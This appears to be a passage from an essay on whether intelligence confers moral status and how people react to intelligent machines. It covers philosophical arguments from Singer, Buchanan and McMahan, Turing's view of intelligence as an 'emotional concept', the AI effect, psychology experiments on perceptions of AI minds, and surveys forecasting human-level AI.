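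Singer gives mental abilities some moral weight. He considers it worse, other things being equal, to kill a being that is aware of itself and has plans for the future. An intelligent being may also suffer in ways that others cannot, as when a prisoner dreads an execution. But in these cases intelligence matters because it adds to a being's interests, and a being without feelings may have no interests.

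If Bentham and Singer are right, a machine that solved every problem better than people but felt nothing would have no moral status, while a much less able machine that could suffer would have some. Intelligence, like strength, would then be useful but would not in itself give anyone moral status.

### People with severe cognitive disabilities

The best argument for sentience concerns human beings who cannot reason well or at all:

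1. Suppose that a being has full moral status only if its rational abilities reach a certain level.
2. Any level high enough to exclude all other animals also excludes some human beings, such as newborn babies and people with the most severe cognitive disabilities.
3. Therefore either these people lack full moral status, or some animals have it, or something besides rational ability confers it.

Almost everyone rejects the first of these conclusions. The Vatican states that a person's dignity does not depend on any particular skill, and remains intact in an unconscious person or an unborn child. Those who base human status on reason therefore need to explain how someone who cannot reason can still have that status.

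One explanation appeals to species. The philosopher Carl Cohen argued in 1986 that humans are the kind of being that can make moral claims, and that humans who cannot make them still belong to that kind. Aquinas's aptitude, which belongs to the nature of every human mind, plays a similar role. James Rachels objected that people should treat individuals according to their own qualities. If a chimpanzee learned to read and talk, it would be unfair to refuse it a place at university because other chimpanzees can't read. Defenders can answer that a university place is a reward for ability, while basic protection is not. This distinction is fair, but it weakens the claim that protection depends on an ability.

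The philosopher Eva Kittay, whose daughter Sesha has severe cognitive disabilities, rejects the comparison with animals. She argues that what people owe Sesha comes from human relationships, because everyone is some mother's child, rather than from her abilities. Singer would reply that racists also feel special ties to their own group. Kittay thinks the cases differ because a family's bond does not require despising anyone else.

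Another explanation appeals to potential, since a baby cannot reason yet but normally will. Singer answers that a potential king does not have a king's rights. In 1972, Michael Tooley imagined a chemical that would give a kitten a mind like a person's, and argued that a kitten would not gain a right to life merely because someone could inject it with the chemical. The appeal to potential also does not cover people whose disabilities will always prevent them from reasoning, so it cannot answer the argument alone.

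None of these replies is easy to apply to machines. A machine has no species, and its "kind" could mean its model, its method of training or computers in general. If potential were enough, an ordinary computer might have moral status because somebody could install a better program on it. A defender can reasonably say that these accounts were meant for living things, but then they can't be used to decide whether a thinking machine would have moral status.

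### Whether a more intelligent machine would outrank people

If greater intelligence always brought higher moral status, a machine more intelligent than any person would outrank everyone. It might then be right to sacrifice a person for the machine's sake, as many people think it right to kill a mouse to save a child. Gifted people would also outrank others. Most people reject both consequences, which is strong evidence that they do not believe intelligence determines moral status, even if they value it highly.

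A threshold avoids the problem. John Rawls compared equal people to points inside a circle, which are all equally inside it even though some are nearer the centre. The philosopher Allen Buchanan argued in *Moral Status and Human Enhancement* (2009) that being a person works this way. Anyone who can respond to moral reasons and hold others to account is a person, and being far better at these things does not make someone more of a person. He was writing about people with artificially improved minds, but the argument applies equally to machines. He was more worried that superior beings might *believe* they had higher status, and that they might have grounds for restricting other people's rights. Adults already restrict children's rights without thinking that children matter less.

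Jeff McMahan, in *Cognitive Disability and Cognitive Enhancement* (2009), took seriously the possibility of a moral status higher than that of persons. Most people think that persons have higher status than mice because of their superior mental capacities. If they are right, it is hard to say why a further improvement of the same size could not raise status again. Putting the last threshold at the level of persons is convenient for persons, and a mouse that could reason about status might put it at the level of mice for the same reason.

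Thomas Douglas (2013) argued that Buchanan had not ruled out such beings, but thought their arrival might be less unjust than it seems. Ordinary people might lose some of their protection from harm, but the new beings would have more, so the overall distribution of protection need not be worse.

Buchanan's threshold has an advantage if moral status depends on whether a being can take part in morality at all, because a superior machine and an ordinary person can both keep a promise. It is harder to defend if status depends on how much understanding or self-control a being has, since these come in degrees. McMahan's argument depends on the second view. Even on that view, intelligence would raise a machine's status only if problem-solving were one of the relevant capacities, and Kant's calculating being shows why someone might deny that it is.

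Valuing sentience most, instead of intelligence, would not guarantee that humans rank highest either. Robert Nozick imagined in 1974 a "utility monster" that gets far more happiness from resources than anyone else, so that maximising happiness would mean giving it everything. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom suggested in 2021 that digital minds might be like this, because engineers could make them experience more, or make more of them. Such minds would then have a stronger claim to resources than humans because of their feelings, even if they were less intelligent.

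### How people have used intelligence to rank one another

People have often acted as though intelligence determined a person's rank. In *Intelligence: A History* (2017), the philosopher Stephen Cave traces the idea from ancient Greece, where Plato thought philosophers should rule. Aristotle went further in his *Politics*, arguing that some people are slaves by nature because they can follow reason but do not have it themselves. He also thought men should rule women because, he said, women's reason lacked authority. Cave argues that Europeans later used the same reasoning to justify ruling peoples they considered less intelligent.

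Intelligence tests made such rankings look scientific. Francis Galton, who studied the inheritance of talent, coined the word "eugenics" in 1883 for the attempt to improve humanity by selective breeding. In 1927, the United States Supreme Court allowed Virginia to sterilise Carrie Buck, whom officials had labelled "feeble-minded". Historians later found that she had done adequately at school. American states sterilised more than 60,000 people under eugenic laws.

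Cave thinks this history helps explain why people fear intelligent machines. People who believe that the more intelligent are entitled to rule the less intelligent will expect a more intelligent machine to rule them. He suggests that the fear comes most easily to Western men at the top of the old intelligence ranking, because they have the most to lose if machines rank above them.

Cave's history is good evidence that people have used intelligence to excuse domination, but much weaker evidence about what causes today's fears. A person can fear an armed robber without believing that a gun gives anyone a right to the money, and can fear a powerful machine in the same way. Cave also points to other traditions, especially in Asia, in which the wise turn away from power and live quietly. Someone who grew up with those stories might expect a superintelligent machine to leave people alone, but the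 stories would be no more reliable a guide to what the machine would do.

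## Experiments and surveys on how people regard machine intelligence

Most people may not share the view of philosophers and theologians who rank intelligence above strength. Psychologists have studied how ordinary people react when machines acquire abilities that only humans used to have. Turing tried a small experiment of this kind in the 1940s, and on one interpretation he thought that whether something is intelligent depends partly on how people react to it.

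### Intelligence as an "emotional concept"

At the end of his 1948 report, *Intelligent Machinery*, Turing called intelligence an "emotional concept". He wrote that whether we regard something as intelligent is "determined as much by our own state of mind and training" as by the thing itself. If we can explain and predict what it does, we are little tempted to think it intelligent. The same machine may therefore seem intelligent to a visitor but not to the engineer who built it.

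Turing illustrated this with chess. Instead of a computer, he used a "paper machine", a person who chose moves by following written rules. A weak chess player in another room played against either the paper machine or a second weak player. Turing wrote that the first player might find it quite difficult to tell which opponent he was facing. He said he had done a less tidy version of this experiment, but he gave no figures.

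The philosopher Diane Proudfoot (2014), in *Turing's Three Senses of "Emotional"*, argues that by "emotional" Turing meant what philosophers now call *response-dependent*. On a response-dependent theory of colour, for example, a thing is red only if it looks red to normal people in normal light. Similarly, appearing intelligent to suitable judges would be part of being intelligent. In Proudfoot's later, more exact version of Turing's criterion, a computer thinks if, in the real world, it appears intelligent in his imitation game to an average questioner who may ask about anything. She presents this as sufficient for thinking but not necessary, since Turing allowed that an intelligent machine might fail.

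Her reading explains why Turing's test depends on fooling a questioner. If he had cared only about the machine's performance, he could have given it problems to solve. Peter Millican, another philosopher, thinks Turing was instead warning that prejudice colours people's judgements of machines. Turing did dismiss some objections to thinking machines as "purely emotional", but Proudfoot thinks he used "emotional" in a different sense there.

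Wheeler (2020), in *Deceptive Appearances*, raises the main objection to Proudfoot's view. He agrees with her that Turing's concept of intelligence was response-dependent, but distinguishes two models of how the responses matter. Roughly, on a *transparency* model, people's responses reveal all there is to know about what intelligence is. On a *reference-fixing* model, the responses only pick out what people are talking about, and the nature of intelligence may be hidden. People first recognised gold by its colour and shine, for example, but fool's gold can look the same and is not gold. Wheeler argues that Proudfoot is committed to the transparency model, that Turing held the reference-fixing one, and that Turing's model is the better one.

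This objection is persuasive, because people can be wrong about whether something is intelligent. Proudfoot allows that the machine's own properties matter as well as the observer's reaction. But on Legg and Hutter's definition, only the machine's success at reaching goals counts, so a machine that nobody recognised as intelligent could still be more intelligent than its makers.

Questioners in a Turing test may also be responding to something other than intelligence. In the experiment reported in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024), people held five-minute typed conversations and then said whether they had been talking to a person. They took GPT-4 for a person 54 per cent of the time, and real people 67 per cent of the time. Their questions and reasons had more to do with style and social or emotional cues than with knowledge or reasoning. This suggests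 that passing such a test is weak evidence of problem-solving ability. It doesn't show that the questioners think intelligence consists of style, since they were looking for whatever would expose a machine.

### The AI effect

People often stop treating a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it. This is known as the *AI effect*, and the computer scientist Larry Tesler is credited with the joke that AI is "whatever hasn't been done yet". Turing made a similar observation in a 1952 radio discussion. He said that if people can see cause and effect at work in a brain, they regard what the brain is doing as "unimaginative donkey-work" rather than thinking.

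*Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?* (Ensmenger, 2011), a history of computer chess, quotes Claude Shannon's 1950 prediction that a good chess program would force people either to admit that machines can think or to restrict their concept of thinking. In 1973 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon still thought that a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual endeavour. As Deep Blue came close to beating Kasparov, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter said, "I used to think chess required thought". He had decided that a machine could play chess without thinking deeply, as an aeroplane flies without flapping its wings.

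One explanation is that people change the definition of intelligence defensively, because they want to keep it for themselves. Another is that they had assumed only a generally intelligent thing could play chess well, and learned otherwise from a program that could do nothing else.

The history of computer chess strongly supports the second explanation. Shannon hoped for a program that examined only promising moves, as a grandmaster does. He described in detail a cruder method that searched large numbers of moves, and he expected it to play slowly and badly. Programmers found that it worked well and improved with every faster computer. They needed chess knowledge mainly to write the formula that scored positions. Human players, by contrast, rarely look more than a move or two ahead and rely on recognising patterns. John McCarthy, who had helped found both AI and computer chess, complained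 in 1997 that the field had bred the equivalent of "very fast fruit flies" instead of doing science. He had good professional reason to celebrate Deep Blue, so defensiveness about human superiority is a poor explanation of his disappointment.

Creativity is a more recent and less clear case. Researchers have usually defined a creative product as original and effective. *Made in the Image of the Creator?* (2026) reports that AI now reaches human levels of both, and that this has prompted a flurry of attempts to redefine creativity in a way that separates humans from machines. One proposal is to require authenticity, which ties a work to its creator's experience, values and feelings. Choosing a criterion because machines fail it looks defensive, but authenticity may have mattered to people all along, without anyone needing to mention it while every creator was human.

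One way to tell the explanations apart is to ask what people have learned about the machine's method. Someone who said before November 2026 that proving the Riemann hypothesis would take real intelligence, and who now denies it, should be able to justify the change with something about how the proof was found, beyond the fact that a machine helped find it.

### Santoro and Monin's experiments

The psychologists Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin noticed that people discussing AlphaGo's victories tended to turn to what AI still could not do. In 2023 they published five studies, with 5,111 participants in all, on whether news about AI changes people's idea of what it is to be human. *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (Simmons, 2023) describes the main ones.

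Santoro and Monin listed 20 human attributes. They expected people to see ten as shared with AI, including using logic, using language and remembering things, and the other ten as distinctively human, including having a sense of humour, being moral and feeling love. A survey of 200 people confirmed the division. Respondents rated humans as more capable than AI on all 20, even at doing computations, but the gap was small for the shared attributes and large for the distinctive ones.

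About 800 other people then read an article, half about an AI revolution and half about the remarkable qualities of trees, and rated how essential each attribute is to being human. Those who had read about AI rated the distinctive attributes as more essential than those who had read about trees did. In a later study, merely mentioning advances in AI had the same effect. Santoro and Monin also tested whether participants were only reacting to a human-like description of something non-human, or giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted, and the increase appeared each time.

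Santoro and Monin had also predicted that people who read about AI would downgrade the attributes humans share with it. Instead, these participants considered logic just as essential to being human as the others did, and gave more weight to love and humour. The researchers called their finding the "AI effect", but it differs from the older habit of that name because the participants did not stop calling anything intelligent.

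An experiment with 400 people in each group will usually detect a difference as small as a fifth of a standard deviation, so a statistically reliable increase may still be small. The comparison with trees also allows another explanation, that participants emphasised love because they were comparing people with AI, not because they felt threatened. Logic and love both distinguish people from trees, but only love is thought to distinguish people from AI. The later study merely mentioned progress, though, so learning how a machine works cannot explain its result.

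Santoro and Monin collected their data before ChatGPT became widely known. In a summary for SPSP, a society of social psychologists, they ask whether people who now use such programs routinely still feel threatened. Jacobs, Pazhoohi and Kingstone (2024), in *Large language models have divergent effects on self-perceptions of mind*, questioned people before and after showing them a language model's responses. Afterwards, participants gave higher ratings to their own abilities to act and to feel, but thought both were less unique to humans.

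The two findings are compatible, because an attribute such as breathing can be essential to humans without being unique to them. But Santoro and Monin's participants had treated feeling as more essential to being human, and Jacobs and colleagues found that contact with a language model made feeling seem less exclusively human. If this holds more widely, people may not be able to rely on feeling for long to set them apart from machines.

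Familiarity may also reduce the sense of threat. Psychologists distinguish *realistic threat* (to things like jobs and safety) from *identity threat* (to what makes people distinctive). *Learning to Prompt in the Classroom to Understand AI Limits* (2023) reports that both fell among 20 students after a class in which they used ChatGPT. Average realistic threat fell from 4.17 to 3.73. This is weak evidence, because there were so few students and the class was designed to show them what AI cannot do.

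### Seeing a mind that acts and a mind that feels

Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner (2007) surveyed more than 2,000 people online about the minds of different beings. Respondents compared characters such as a baby, a frog, a man, a robot and God, two at a time, on mental capacities such as feeling pain and making plans. Two dimensions accounted for nearly all the differences. *Experience* covers capacities such as hunger, fear and pleasure, and *agency* covers capacities such as self-control, memory and planning. Adults scored high on both. People gave the robot some agency but almost no experience, and the baby the reverse.

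Intelligence, understood as the ability to solve problems, is closer to agency than to experience, though agency also includes morality and self-control. People could therefore accept that machines are intelligent and still see a great difference between machines and themselves. *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* (Colombatto, Birch and Fleming, 2025) likewise distinguishes the belief that language models have experiences from the belief that they can reason and plan. In another study, *Portraying large language models as machines, tools, or companions*, viewers most readily attributed capacities of the mind to language models, then those of the heart, then those of the body.

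Yet people do not seem to grant machines much agency either. *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025) reports a study in which 975 people rated 26 entities. They placed AI systems between inanimate objects and ants for agency, and judged ChatGPT no more capable of pleasure and pain than a rock. Since some AI systems can write essays and ants cannot, participants were evidently not rating agency by the difficulty of the tasks an entity can do. They may have been rating whether it acts on its own account. They did, however, hold a self-driving Tesla as morally responsible for harm as they held a chimpanzee.

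### Intellect compared with strength and speed

None of these experiments shows that people mind being surpassed in intelligence more than in strength. To test this directly, researchers could tell some people about a machine that reasons better than humans and others about an equally surprising machine that lifts or runs better, then measure identity threat in both groups. Santoro and Monin used trees as their comparison, and their list of attributes did not include strength or speed.

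Kumar Yogeeswaran and colleagues (2016) showed people videos of robots and told some viewers that the robots could outperform humans. Those viewers found a robot that looked almost exactly like a person more threatening than one that was obviously a machine. The other viewers found the two about equally threatening. But the robots were said to be better at both physical and mental tasks, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of strength and intellect.

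Whether a machine resembles people may matter more to them than whether it surpasses them. According to *AI-induced dehumanization*, people who see a machine show social and emotional abilities attribute a human-like mind to it, and then regard actual people as less human. LSE's *How friendly AI makes us treat real people worse* reports the opposite result for robots with extreme abilities that no human has, which made people seem more human. A crane's strength may be harmless to human pride because a crane is nothing like a person. If so, a machine that reasoned in a very alien way might trouble people less than a less intelligent one that chatted pleasantly, though the studies did not test this.

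*Exposure to automation explains religious declines* describes an experiment with a better comparison than trees. In it, 1,400 people read about three advances either in AI or in other sciences, matched by subject. Reading about AI lowered religious conviction more. People apparently do not react to AI just as they would to any impressive invention, though the experiment did not measure whether they felt surpassed.

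### Surveys of researchers and the public

In October 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI journals and conferences. They asked when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", and told respondents to consider what would be feasible, not what people would adopt, and to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The combined forecast gave a 50 per cent chance of this by 2047, 13 years earlier than in a similar survey a year before.

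The researchers' answers depended heavily on wording. When Grace and colleagues asked about machines that could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people, the date for a 50 per cent chance was 2116, 69 years later than the date for every *task*. An occupation is made up of tasks, so a machine that could do every task should be able to do every occupation. The gap suggests that many respondents did not have a settled view.

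In March 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published a survey of 475 people, mostly academics. Of these, 76 per cent thought that scaling up the approaches of the time was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence. People who held this view could still expect another method to succeed. The respondents answered more than a year before the mathematical proofs of 2026.

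Members of the public have sometimes expected such machines sooner than researchers have. Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed 2,000 American adults in June 2018 about machines able to do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median human. The median respondent gave a 54 per cent chance that these would exist by 2028. This was an easier standard than doing every task better than human workers, so comparing the dates overstates the difference between the public and the researchers.

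More recent polls have often asked what people want rather than what they expect. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, surveyed 2,000 American adults in autumn 2025. It found that 64 per cent thought superhuman AI should never be developed, or should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable. Most people who want to restrict such a machine presumably think somebody might manage to build it.

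Turing thought it absurd to use a Gallup poll to settle whether machines can think. The philosopher Shlomo Danziger nevertheless interprets him as saying that a machine is intelligent only if society is prepared to see it as intelligent. On that view, a poll would be direct evidence of whether machines are intelligent. If intelligence is instead the ability to solve problems and reach goals, a poll shows what people believe, fear or would permit, but their opinions don't change how well a machine solves problems.

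Researchers' opinions carry more weight because researchers know the methods and may have good reasons for their forecasts. But the evidence is in those reasons, which a percentage does not show. The forecasts have also been unstable, and Tao's guess of 2050 for an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis was wrong by more than two decades. A researcher who says machines will never surpass people might mean that it is impossible, that it is too expensive, or that governments will prevent it. Only the first would answer whether people can create something more intelligent than themselves.
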